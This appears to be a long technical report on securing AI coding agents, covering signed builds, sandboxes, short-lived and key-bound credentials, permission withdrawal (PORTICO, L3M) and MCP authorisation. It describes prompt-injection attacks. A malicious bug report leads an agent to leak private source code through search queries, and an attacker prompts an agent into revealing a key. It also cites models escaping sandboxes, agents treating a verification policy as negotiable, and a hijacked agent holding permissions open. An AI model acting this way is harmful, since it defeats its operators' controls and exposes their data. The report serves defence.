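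A public log of signatures makes the theft of a signing key easier to discover. The launcher refuses any program that arrives without proof that its signature is in the log, so a thief has to publish the malicious signature before using it. The company watches the log for signatures it did not make. The log stores its entries as a tree of hashes, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Altering an old entry changes the hash at the top of the tree. Independent observers need to compare the top hashes that the launcher and the company receive, or a dishonest log operator could show them different versions of the log. Even an honest log only exposes the theft, and the malicious program may run for some time before anyone reacts.

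Apple notes that a new version of a cloud AI service may start recording more user data without any way for researchers to detect it. A public log at least lets them see that the operator has signed a new version.

An attacker who compromises the build server may not need the signing key. The engineers review harmless source code, the server inserts a malicious function while compiling it, and the company signs the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an "extremely fruitful target". Their preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces identical bytes. A second party compiles the source on its own machine and compares hashes, and any difference exposes the tampering.

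Builds of the same source often differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the output. Compiling the program, assembling the system image, and packaging that image for the TEE all have to be reproducible. This is practical for at least some projects. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Where exact reproduction isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest tools that compare the compiled program with its source, which requires more judgement than comparing two hashes.

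Reproducible builds do not help if both builders use the same compromised compiler, because both will produce the same malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that a vendor's build tools for Intel SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could alter them. The builders therefore also need to check their tools, and preferably get them from different sources.

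### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 41 of the harness has a flaw that lets a malicious file take control of it. The company fixes the flaw in version 42, but the signature on version 41 remains valid. An administrator at the cloud provider can keep the old file, start it on the rented machine, and exploit the flaw to read the repository token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the equivalent attack on TEEs, which they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which an attacker brings back a retired program with a known flaw to gain access to decrypted weights.

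The usual defence is a minimum version number, which the launcher must keep somewhere the administrator cannot reset. A file on the machine's disk is unsuitable because the administrator can restore an old copy of the disk. The company can instead compile the number into the launcher, so that raising the minimum creates a new launcher with a new hash. It must then remove the old launcher's hash from the verifier's list, or the administrator can go back to the old launcher.

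Alternatively, the launcher can record the harness's version in the measured log and leave the verifier to enforce the minimum. The verifier is on the company's premises, so the administrator cannot roll back its setting. Version 41 could still start, but it would receive no token or decryption key.

The company also needs to separate security fixes from ordinary releases. If version 43 is slow, the company may want to return to version 42, but a minimum that rises with every release would prevent this. A second number that increases only when a release fixes a security flaw avoids the problem.

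### Code that the agent writes

The script in the last row of the earlier table is the hard case because the agent writes such scripts all day and engineers can't review each one. A server that signed whatever the agent produced would also sign scripts from a hijacked agent, so its signature would be worthless. In practice, the company signs the Python interpreter, and the launcher treats the scripts as data that the interpreter reads.

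The company can approve a sandbox that limits what scripts can reach, whatever they contain. The launcher starts a signed sandbox and measures the file that sets its limits. The coding agent's scripts might have write access to one copy of the repository, ten minutes to run, and no network connection. The harness keeps the repository token outside the sandbox and uploads the finished fix itself. The company learns from the attestation which limits were in force, but nothing about the scripts.

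A TEE cannot do this job because it does not stop a script inside the virtual machine from connecting to outside systems. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that confidential containers, which run each workload in a small protected virtual machine, do not cover flaws in the application or network security outside the protected hardware.

The sandbox must also prevent code from escaping. Rashidi's survey covers SandboxEscapeBench, which places models in containers with deliberate weaknesses of known types. Capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses. A real 2024 flaw in runc, software that starts many containers, let a specially made container reach the host's files. A full virtual machine gives scripts less shared software to attack than an ordinary container does. Rashidi also finds that researchers almost never compare sandboxes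 and permission systems on the same benchmark, so there is little evidence about which gives more protection for the effort.

Running the code in a different account from the rest of the agent adds another boundary. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* describes an Amazon service that does this, launched as a preview with the December announcement. Amazon runs the agent and stores its memory, while the agent's tools and the code it runs stay in the customer's account.

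**Fix the tool set at the start.** *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests settling the agent's complete list of tools before the session begins and including them in the initial measurement. For three tools, the launcher could record

T = H(H(repository tool) || H(test runner) || H(interpreter)).

A service that receives the report could then check that the tools had not changed since someone signed them and that the agent had no other tools. In their paper, Kurtz and Krawiecka present the idea as speculative and say it would not prove that the tools suit the task or that the signed code has no flaws. The check's value depends on how carefully the signer examined each tool.

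Measuring an agent's tools works well when the tools are narrow, as with an agent that only reads invoices and fills in a payment form. It helps much less with a coding agent whose tools include an interpreter, because the interpreter will run any script. If a tool only passes requests to an outside service, the measurement covers the local connector but none of the service's code.

The software that enforces the list must be separate from the model. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents had a policy of verifying each other's identity. In one run, they agreed that only one of them would verify the other. The researchers concluded that the models had treated the policy as negotiable.

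*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness built at Amazon that lets an agent write new tools without gaining new permissions. The harness is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs. A person writes a grant listing what the agent may do. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each permission in the grant. Every operation that touches a file, a process or the network requires one of these tokens, which are values inside the program, not signed messages.

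Suppose the agent keeps searching the source code for unfinished work. Instead of reading each file through the model, it can write a short Lean program to do the search. The harness makes three checks before offering this program as a tool the next time the agent starts:

1. The source may contain only permitted kinds of code. The harness makes part of this check before processing the source fully, because Lean can execute code while doing so.
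2. The program must declare the kinds of operation it uses. If it tries to fetch a web page without declaring network access, it fails Lean's type check (the compiler's test that each part of a program is used consistently).
3. The agent must already hold tokens for everything declared.

The search program declares only file reading, so it passes the checker and can run even though no engineer has seen or signed it. The company has approved the grant and the checker instead.

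Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of the individual checks and state where each proof stops.

| What L3M proves | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| An agent cannot give itself permissions, and a new child agent never receives more than its parent has | Changes that a person later makes to the grants |
| The harness creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | Whether code can forge a token: a check during the build prevents this, without a proof |
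| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories | Links that lead elsewhere, which the harness checks while running |
| An admitted program directly uses only permitted building blocks | Whether malicious source can affect the machine while Lean loads it |

The paper states that "There is no session-wide safety theorem" and argues, without proof, that the checks together make the system secure. The design assumes that an attacker can take full control of what the model asks for, and it aims only to keep the resulting damage within what the grant allows. It does not guarantee secrecy, because an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file and upload the file if its grant allows uploads.

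L3M's security also depends on the Linux kernel, Lean's compiler and the other programs it runs. An administrator who controls the rented machine could alter any of these, so the company would still need a launcher and attestation underneath L3M. The launcher would have to measure the grant along with the harness.

The type check applies to tools written in Lean, but the coding agent has to run Python tests. L3M runs these in a sandbox without network access, and by default a second model reviews every command. L3M can also run build instructions that a person has read and approved. It stores a hash of the approved files, so any edit cancels the approval, much as a changed harness fails the launcher's check.

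Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each task in each configuration.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with command-line access, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or limited tools | 27.0% |
| The same, without agent-written tools | 24.3% |

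Eisenach and colleagues conclude that limited tools achieve about two thirds of what command-line access does. The share is just over half when counted by successful attempts, with 18 for limited tools and 34 for command-line access. The gain from agent-written tools, 27.0% against 24.3%, is one task out of 37, which is too small to show that they help. L3M also solved far fewer tasks than Claude Code even with command-line access, which Eisenach and colleagues attribute to a lack of tuning. The experiment shows that strict limits reduce performance on command-line work, but not how much of that loss better engineering could recover.

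### When approved tools combine

Suppose the company gives its agent two more approved tools, one that reads files in the private repository and one that searches public documentation on the web. Engineers have reviewed both tools, the launcher has checked their signatures, and the attestation report lists their hashes. An attacker then files a bug report with instructions to read a private source file and search for its contents. The agent follows the instructions and sends the file as search queries, 2,000 characters at a time. At that rate, a megabyte of source code leaves in about 500 searches. Both tools work as their reviewers intended, and neither could have sent the code out without the other.

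Kurtz and Krawiecka call this the composition problem, and their example is also an agent that combines legitimate parts into a way to extract data. Reviewing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical, since twenty tools form 190 pairs and about a million possible sets. L3M's proofs do not help either, because they concern what each individual call may do. Eisenach and colleagues say that if a person grants one agent both the private source code and unrestricted network access, L3M will not prevent it.

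Their remedy is to divide the work between two agents. The first can read the source code but has no network access. The second can search the web but cannot see the source. The first sends a question, such as a request for recent work on a certain algorithm, and the second replies with a summary. Let S be the source code, M everything the first agent sends, E everything the second agent sends to the outside world, and Z the information that is already public. If the second agent learns about the source only through M, then

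I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here I is the information one quantity carries about another, H(M | Z) is the information content of M given what is public, and k is the length of M in bytes. If M is a single 200-byte message, at most 1,600 bits about the source code can leave, however many searches the second agent makes. With a single agent, the 500 searches could carry up to eight million bits.

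The bound holds only if M always has the same length, because a varying length could itself carry information. The company must also rule out other channels between the agents, such as shared files or the timing of messages, or count them as part of M. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the amount sent. Those 200 bytes could still do great harm, because they could hold five 40-character access tokens. The first agent should therefore have no access to such tokens.

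The company can apply a simpler rule at start-up because the tool set is known by then. The launcher could reject any configuration that gives one agent access to both private files and an unrestricted network. For the coding agent, the rule must cover the sandbox's limits as well as the named tools, because a Python script can bypass those tools.

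## What is gained by letting credentials expire?

The launcher decides once, at start-up, which programs and tools the agent will have. The agent's credentials then stay in use for minutes or hours. In that time someone may steal them, the task may end, or the company may stop trusting the machine. An expiry time limits how long an old decision stays in force, even if nobody notices that it is out of date.

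Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, gave users a ticket after they typed their password once. The ticket typically worked for about eight hours, so one left behind on a shared workstation was useless the next day. In 1989 Gray and Cheriton applied a similar idea, the lease, to file servers. A server that lets a client keep a copy of a file needs the client's agreement before the file changes. If the client has crashed and can't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. The company can likewise wait for credentials to expire when its rented machine stops responding.

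OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf, issues access tokens that usually last minutes or hours. SPIFFE, a newer standard, gives programs their own identities as short-lived certificates. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, checks the machine and the program before issuing a certificate, which lasts an hour by default. NIST names both standards as foundations for agent identity. It also observes that organisations commonly run short-lived agents, but not all realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

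### What the token contains

An OAuth access token is often a JSON Web Token, a short signed text with standard fields. The coding agent's token might contain the following.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The repository service's token issuer | Says whose signature to check |
| Subject | Coding agent, task 318 | Identifies who is making the request |
| Audience | The repository servers | Stops other services from accepting the token |
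| Scope | Write to one named repository | Limits what the holder may do |
| Issue time | 14:00:00 | Shows how old the token is |
| Expiry | 14:15:00 | Says when to start refusing it |

A repository server can check a credential's signature and expiry time with the issuer's public key and a clock, without contacting the issuer. A thief who changes the expiry time from 14:15 to 18:15 invalidates the signature.

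Expiry works only if the server checks it. *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), a post from the software company Red Hat, describes expiry checks in current agent systems as inconsistent and recommends making them on every call. It also describes how a program can exchange a broad token for one with a narrower scope, a different audience and a shorter life. The new token keeps the original subject and names the program that requested the exchange.

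### How much a shorter lifetime saves

If a token lasts L minutes and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief has L/2 minutes on average to use it. An attack that takes t minutes has a 1 − t/L chance of finishing before the token expires, or zero if t is longer than L.

| Token lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Calls at 10 a minute | Chance that a five-minute attack finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
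| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 25 | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 75 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 300 | 92% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 648,000 | Over 99.9% |

Replacing a 90-day token with a 15-minute one cuts the average exposure by a factor of 8,640. But even a 15-minute lifetime would often have been too long to stop the five-minute theft that Microsoft disclosed.

Expiry helps even more when the thief finds the token late. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Suppose a thief finds a log at a random moment in the 90 days after the harness wrote it. A 90-day token in that log will still work for 45 days on average. A 15-minute token will have expired in all but one of 8,640 cases.

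These figures hold only if the thief takes one copy and leaves. An intruder who stays on the machine can copy each new token as it arrives. If the company takes three days to discover the intruder, the intruder has three days of access, whether through one 90-day token or 288 tokens of 15 minutes each. The short lifetime helps only after the company has rebuilt the machine. The last stolen token then stops working within 15 minutes, while a 90-day token would keep working until it expired or somebody revoked it.

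Silverlock adds a maximum lifetime for the whole task, which renewals cannot extend. If the limit is two hours, the intruder loses access when the task does, but can copy the next task's tokens if they are still on the machine.

Ten calls a minute is the pace of an agent that waits for its model between calls, but a thief's script doesn't have to wait. At 100 calls a second, it could make 45,000 in 7.5 minutes. Some attacks, such as pushing a malicious commit, need only one call, which a hijacked agent can make with its own valid token.

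Expiry does not help against a thief who has the issuer's signing key, because the thief can create tokens with any expiry time. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft prompted by attacks on major cloud providers, therefore recommends time limits for signing keys as well as tokens, and limits on how widely services trust each key.

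### Tokens that need a key

Kerberos tickets came with a secret session key, and the user's machine had to prove that it had the key, so copying the ticket alone was not enough. OAuth's bearer tokens lack this protection, but key-bound tokens restore it. The issuer puts a hash of the client's public key or certificate in the token, and the service accepts the token only from a client that has the matching private key.

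One of the two standard ways to prove this is mutual TLS. In an ordinary TLS connection only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves during the handshake that it has the private key. The service then hashes the client's certificate and compares it with the hash in the token. This can be awkward when a separate machine handles encryption at the edge of the service's network, because that machine must reliably pass the certificate on.

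DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) avoids this difficulty by putting the proof in the request itself. The harness signs a short statement containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and can reject a request whose number it has already seen. Silverlock points out that the proof does not cover the request's body, its query parameters or the arguments of a tool call. When the coding agent pushes its fix, the proof covers the repository's address but not the commits. A faulty or malicious program that handles the request after the harness signs it could replace the commits. In Silverlock's design, the harness freezes the complete request, authorises that version and sends it unchanged.

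The rented machine already has a suitable key pair, whose public key, 6e03, appeared in its attestation report. If the issuer binds the repository token to that key, only the software that passed attestation can use the token, and a copy in a log is useless without the private key. The private key must stay with the harness, where neither the model nor the Python interpreter can reach it. An intruder who controls the harness can still make it sign requests, but only while they remain on the machine.

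### Attesting again before renewal

OAuth clients often renew access with a refresh token, a second credential that may last for days or weeks. If the refresh token is a bearer token, a thief who copies it can also obtain new access tokens, which removes much of the benefit of short-lived access tokens. The machine in the running example has no refresh token and instead attests again ten minutes into each access token's lifetime, using a new challenge and the same public key, 6e03. The issuer checks the verifier's result, confirms that the task is still open and within its maximum lifetime, and issues a new token bound to that key.

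Expiring credentials let the company withdraw its approval without contacting the machine. Once it removes a flawed kernel's hash from the verifier's list, machines running that kernel can no longer renew their credentials.

Withdrawing access can take longer than the token's lifetime, because the verifier's result may also remain valid. Suppose results last 10 minutes and tokens last 15. A machine passes attestation at 14:00, and the company removes the kernel's hash a second later. The machine can use its old result until 14:10 to obtain a token that works until 14:25. The longest delay is the sum of the two lifetimes, 25 minutes. The company could reduce it to 15 by allowing 5 minutes for results and 10 for tokens, or by having the issuer consult the verifier at every renewal.

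Silverlock's renewals also recheck the task's original limits and any permissions the agent has lost since it started, so a new token cannot restore those permissions. But renewal only catches changes that the verifier or the issuer can detect, so an intruder in the running kernel or a hijacked agent will still pass the check.

### Withdrawing a token early

Revocation cancels a token before it expires. The repository servers can check each token with the issuer on every call, or regularly download the issuer's list of revoked tokens.

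| | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Up to the rest of the token's life | Almost none with a check on every call; otherwise until the next list arrives |
| What must happen | Time passes | Someone detects a problem, and the news reaches every server |
| Dependence on a central service | At each renewal | At each call or list update |
| If a message gets lost | Access still ends | Access continues until expiry |

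IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, considers real-time revocation the ideal and short lifetimes important for organisations that are not ready for it. Short lifetimes are also useful to an organisation with excellent revocation, because a stolen credential expires even if nobody notices the theft. Revocation is faster once someone notices. An attacker used METR's stolen key for three weeks, and revocation could have helped only from the moment METR noticed.

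Expiry and revocation also make each other easier to manage. A revocation list only has to include tokens that have not yet expired, so an entry can be removed after 15 minutes if tokens last 15 minutes, but may have to stay for three months if they last 90 days. Galluzzo and Regenscheid set a baseline lifetime that can vary depending on whether a system has revocation and can detect compromise. In their draft, they also ask how widely government systems use such measures. In its October 2026 principles for agents, NIST calls for access that is both temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

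Neither method can undo a call that has already finished. A call in progress is harder to stop, because the server may have approved it just before the revocation arrived. The server has to check again immediately before making the change, or handle calls and revocations one at a time.

### When the subtask ends before the token does

If the coding agent pushes its fix four minutes after receiving its token, it keeps write access it no longer needs for another eleven minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes this as permission that lasts longer than the reason for it. The paper presents PORTICO, a program between the model and its tools that withdraws a permission when the relevant part of the task is finished.

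A person first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary permission. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent must add a timeout setting to one source file and carry the change into a second.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
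2. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates a handle, a reference to an entry in its own records that names the file and the permitted operations.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file through the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests and they pass. It closes the permission and removes the handle from the tools it offers the model.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

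The file's name may still be in the model's input, but the name alone does not give access. PORTICO doesn't need a clock because it keeps the records itself. A permission can close when tests pass, when a phase ends, or when a person decides to close it. The model's claim to have finished does not close a permission, and the model cannot reopen a closed one just by requesting it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the agent the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Most of the tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model. In the first test below, both versions completed all ten runs and stayed within the contract until the permission closed, so withdrawal was the only difference.

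| Attempted use after the permission closed | PORTICO allowed | Version without withdrawal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a file | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scripted writes to files | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Model told to reuse an old permission on files, Git or the network | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The clean split results partly from the design, since a system that never withdraws permissions has no basis for refusing. Santos-Grueiro calls the scripted writes a check that the protocol works as specified, and says the follow-up tests with live agents do not estimate how often attacks succeed. The results show that PORTICO enforces its rule, but not how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in ordinary work.

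Withdrawal also stopped some legitimate work. In supplementary tests on real code repositories, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model configuration, while a version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some contracts closed a permission too early or offered no approved way to reopen it, and some models did not request it again. On 37 controlled tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 87% of runs, against 97% for a fixed list of permissions. That gap also includes the effect of PORTICO's narrower permissions, so the 42 combinations are a better measure of how much work withdrawal prevents. When the agent could not request anything beyond its starting permissions, it completed only 21% of runs.

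Removing old handles from the model's view may also lead it to waste fewer attempts on things it cannot do, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of tests, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden attempts, compared with 84 when the model could still see the wider range of options. In another set, PORTICO blocked 48, compared with 39 with the wider view.

PORTICO's protection depends on its contract being correct. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the wrong file in a contract, PORTICO allowed access to it. Rashidi finds that every enforcement system in the survey assumes an honest policy author. PORTICO also controls only the calls that pass through it, so it could not control calls from a Python script with its own route to the network.

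Relying on an event instead of a time limit to end access is not always safe, because a hijacked agent could deliberately keep its tests failing and hold the permission open until another closing event, such as the end of the phase. The company can use both, withdrawing access when the tests pass or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first. It must also revoke the repository token itself, because closing a handle inside PORTICO does not stop the repository service from accepting a copy of the token.

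### Clocks, long tasks and outages

The issuer's clock and the repository servers' clocks may differ. If the coding agent's token expires at 14:15, a server whose clock is two minutes slow accepts it until 14:17, and one whose clock is two minutes fast starts refusing it at 14:13. Services usually tolerate a small difference, and Kerberos systems have traditionally allowed five minutes. Five extra minutes lengthen a 15-minute token's life by a third, but they make a one-minute token last six times as long as intended. Very short lifetimes are therefore of little use unless the servers keep accurate time. The rented machine's clock does not matter here, because the repository service checks the token. A machine's own clock matters much more when permission has to expire on hardware that the other party controls.

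If the coding agent's tests take two hours, a harness that renews its token every ten minutes needs about 12 tokens. Each renewal can fail, and the agent has write access throughout, although it needs it only at the end. The harness can instead wait until the fix is ready and then request a two-minute token for the push. This works because the coding agent's writes come in one short burst. An agent that constantly updates a database would have to keep renewing its token.

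A single operation can also outlast its token. If a server checks the token only when a connection opens, a connection opened at 14:14 may carry new requests long after the token expires at 14:15. Checking the token on every request prevents most of this, but the service still has to decide whether to let a large upload finish if the token expires partway through. Silverlock's design closes or reauthorises open connections when an agent loses a permission, and the same rule would work for expiry.

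Short-lived tokens make agents more vulnerable to outages. Suppose the issuer fails at 14:00 and every harness renews when five minutes remain. Running agents then have between 5 and 15 minutes left on their tokens, so the first lose write access at 14:05 and the last by 14:15. With 90-day tokens, the outage would affect hardly any agents. Requiring fresh attestation adds a second point of failure, the verifier. If the issuer and verifier each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, renewal is unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for the issuer alone. Backup servers reduce this downtime, and renewing five minutes early lets agents keep working through shorter outages.

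Tokens that last longer would let agents keep working through longer outages, but they would give a thief the same extra time to use a stolen one. The company could also have the repository servers accept expired tokens while the issuer is down. That would give an attacker a reason to overload the issuer, since a stolen token would keep working until the overload ended. Silverlock holds that the services that make and share access decisions must fail closed, meaning they refuse access when they cannot check it.

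Refusing is the right choice for the coding agent, because a bug fix can usually wait half an hour. It is harder to justify for an agent that keeps a hospital's appointment system running, where suddenly losing access could do more harm than a brief extension. In that case, the operator could let the agent keep reading for a fixed period but block all changes, and give a staff member a separate emergency credential for urgent changes.

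## How is an individual tool call authorised?

The coding agent might make dozens of calls before its fifteen-minute repository token expires. The token shows that the agent is allowed to write to one repository, but not whether a particular write belongs to the task. Software between the model and the repository has to check that for each call.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the agent has fixed the bug and wants to push the change to a new branch, fix-318, of a repository called "billing".

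1. The model writes a tool call that names the push tool, the repository and the branch.
2. The harness passes the call to a policy check, a separate program with a written list of what the task allows. The list permits pushes to fix-318 only, so the check would refuse a push to the main branch even though the token covers the whole repository.
3. A credential broker, the only program on the machine that holds the token, adds it to the request and signs the request with the private key that matches 6e03.
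4. The repository server checks the token and the signature. It then applies its own rules, such as requiring a person's review before a change reaches the main branch.
5. The broker receives the reply, removes any secrets and returns the rest to the harness, which adds it to the model's input.

| Party | Has the repository token? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No | Proposes the call |
| Policy check | No | Allows or refuses it |
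| Credential broker | Yes, and the private key | Sends it |
| Repository server | Receives the token, but not the private key | Checks the token and makes the change |
| Python interpreter | No | Runs the tests |

The model should never see the token, so that the company doesn't have to rely on the model to keep it secret. Anything in the model's input can reappear in its output. An attacker could hide a request for the token in a bug report, much as METR's attacker prompted an agent into revealing a key. Even without an attacker, the model might copy the token into a commit message, and many harnesses log the whole conversation, which would include the token.

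*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a similar broker, called a wallet, which runs as a separate process. The agent can ask the wallet to prove something to a service, but cannot read the credentials inside. Ideally, the wallet sends the proof straight to the service and tells the agent only whether it succeeded. It also gives the same message for every refusal, since an attacker could use different messages to work out the rules. A hijacked agent can still ask for anything the rules allow.

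A person could approve each call instead, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, where people who see too many requests click "allow" without reading them. Approving 200 calls at ten seconds each would take more than half an hour. NIST mentions "flight plans" as one remedy, where a person approves the agent's planned actions in advance. The company could then reserve individual approval for rare and serious calls, such as merging into the main branch.

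### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which an MCP server offers tools and an MCP client, usually part of the harness, calls them. According to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, MCP originated at Anthropic, which donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation. The company could run an MCP server that offers the push tool and translates each call into the repository service's own format.

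In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026), the client acts as an OAuth client on behalf of the data's owner. An authorisation server, which may be part of the MCP server or separate from it, issues the client's tokens. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than two parties, and that its authorisation relationships may cross organisations.

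The revision of 28 July 2026 includes these rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

| Rule | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| The client states which server it wants a token for, and a server rejects tokens issued for other servers | Using a token from one server at another |
| A server never passes the client's token on to another service | The same, through an intermediary |
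| The client creates a secret when a login starts and proves that it has the secret when it collects the token | Stealing the temporary code that a login produces |
| The client checks which authorisation server sent a reply | Tricking the client into sending one server's code or token to another |

Under the second rule, the company's MCP server must get its own token from the repository service's authorisation server rather than forward the coding agent's token. If it forwarded the agent's token, the repository service would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server, and anyone who stole one could bypass the MCP server and its checks.

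The July revision also made each request stand alone, as Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains. Previously, a client opened a session with a server and put the session's number on every request. The tool's name now appears in both the request's header and its body, and the server rejects the request if the two differ. Without this check, an attacker could write "search" in the header to get past a gateway that reads only headers, and call a deletion tool in the body. Such a gateway still cannot distinguish a push to fix-318 from one to the main branch, because the branch is in the body.

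These rules help only where servers apply them. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorisation optional. It specified that local servers, which communicate with the client through standard input and output, should take credentials from the environment. Coding agents get a developer's SSH key and cloud profile in the same way.

Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a promotional article, reports a May 2026 study in which Fudan University researchers found 7,973 reachable MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. Some of those may be harmless, since a server that searches public documentation does not need a login. The researchers also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown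 client register itself automatically. The July revision of the MCP specification discourages this method and recommends instead that clients publish a description of themselves at a web address.

Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. In November 2026, two of MCP's lead maintainers announced a schedule of two releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). This should at least make updates easier to plan.

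### Token exchange and the confused deputy

The token described earlier named the coding agent as its subject. Often an agent acts for a particular person instead. Suppose a developer, Mara, can write to 40 repositories and asks the agent to fix a bug in one of them. If the agent used her login token, it could write to all 40. Token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020, lets it trade that token for a narrower one:

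1. The credential broker sends the company's token issuer Mara's token and the agent's own credential. It asks for permission to write to "billing" through the MCP server.
2. The issuer checks that Mara may write to "billing" and that this agent may act for her.
3. The issuer returns a token for that repository only. The token names Mara as the subject and the agent as the program acting for her.
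4. The MCP server uses that token to request another one, for the repository service.

| | Mara's login token | Token for the MCP server | Token for the repository service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mara | Mara | Mara |
| Acting program | None | Coding agent | MCP server, previously the coding agent |
| Audience | Company's token issuer | MCP server | Repository servers |
| Scope | 40 repositories | Write to "billing" | Write to "billing" |

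The repository service belongs to another business, so its issuer must create the last token and trust the company's issuer to vouch for Mara.

The exchange is meant to prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them for a caller who has fewer. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory that also held the billing file. A user who lacked that permission asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

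The company's MCP server could make the same mistake. Suppose it uses a single token that covers all 40 repositories, and a contractor who may read only the documentation requests a file from "billing". The repository service receives the MCP server's token and sends the file. With token exchange, the MCP server has to present the contractor's token to the issuer, which refuses the request because the contractor has no access to "billing".

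A variant of the attack targets the login. Suppose Mara once approved the MCP server at the repository service, which stored her approval. An attacker registers a malicious client with the MCP server and sends Mara a link that starts a login for that client. The repository service skips the approval page because she has already approved the MCP server, and the attacker's client gets access to her repositories. MCP servers that log in to other services in this way must therefore get the user's approval for each newly registered client.

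Token exchange has two weaknesses. The issuer decides how far to narrow the new token, and an issuer that returns access to all 40 repositories still complies with the standard. The standard also requires services to base their decisions on the subject and the current acting program, and to treat earlier programs in the chain as information only. The repository service therefore has to trust that every issuer narrowed the permission correctly.

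The exchange also does little to help when the model itself is the confused deputy. For example, a malicious bug report could persuade the agent to misuse "billing", which Mara can access and the narrow token covers. According to Biometric Update, NIST believes that stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together, including least privilege and access decisions that do not depend on a model's judgement.

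### Access lists and capability tokens

The repository service could store an access list for each repository, naming everyone who may use it, or it could accept capability tokens, which are signed statements that contain the permission. Subramanian and Sengupta explain the difference with a table that has a row for each resource and a column for each user. An access list is one row, which the service keeps. A capability token contains entries from one column, and the user or agent holds it.

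Delegation is awkward with access lists. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who can read Alice's file and wants Carol to read it too. Bob has to ask Alice to change the list. If she is away, he may simply give Carol his password. Agents make this harder because one agent may start several others that each last a few minutes, and editing a list for each would be tedious. With capability tokens, Bob can sign a narrower token for Carol himself.

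| | Access list | Capability token |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on access | The list's owner adds an entry | The holder signs a narrower token |
| Finding out who has access | Read the list | May require collecting tokens from many holders |
| Withdrawing access | Delete the entry | Wait for expiry, or tell every service that accepts the token |
| Confused deputy | The deputy uses its own permission | The deputy can use the token that the caller supplied |

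The last row shows why capabilities appeal to security researchers. Hardy's user gave the compiler only a file name, and the compiler supplied the permission. If the user had been required to hand over a capability for the output file, they would not have had one for the billing records. The protection disappears if the deputy also has a broad token of its own and uses that instead.

Most real systems combine access lists with signed tokens. The company's issuer checks an access list to see what Mara may do, then signs a token containing a small part of those permissions.

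### A chain that can only narrow

Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs apply capability tokens to booking a holiday. A user wants a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris for up to $5,000. A coordinating agent, Atlas, divides the work among specialist agents, including Skyway for flights and Haven for hotels.

| | User's token for Atlas | Atlas's token for Skyway |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | User | Atlas |
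| Permission | Arrange and hold the trip's reservations | Search for and hold flights |
| Spending limit | $5,000 | $1,500 |
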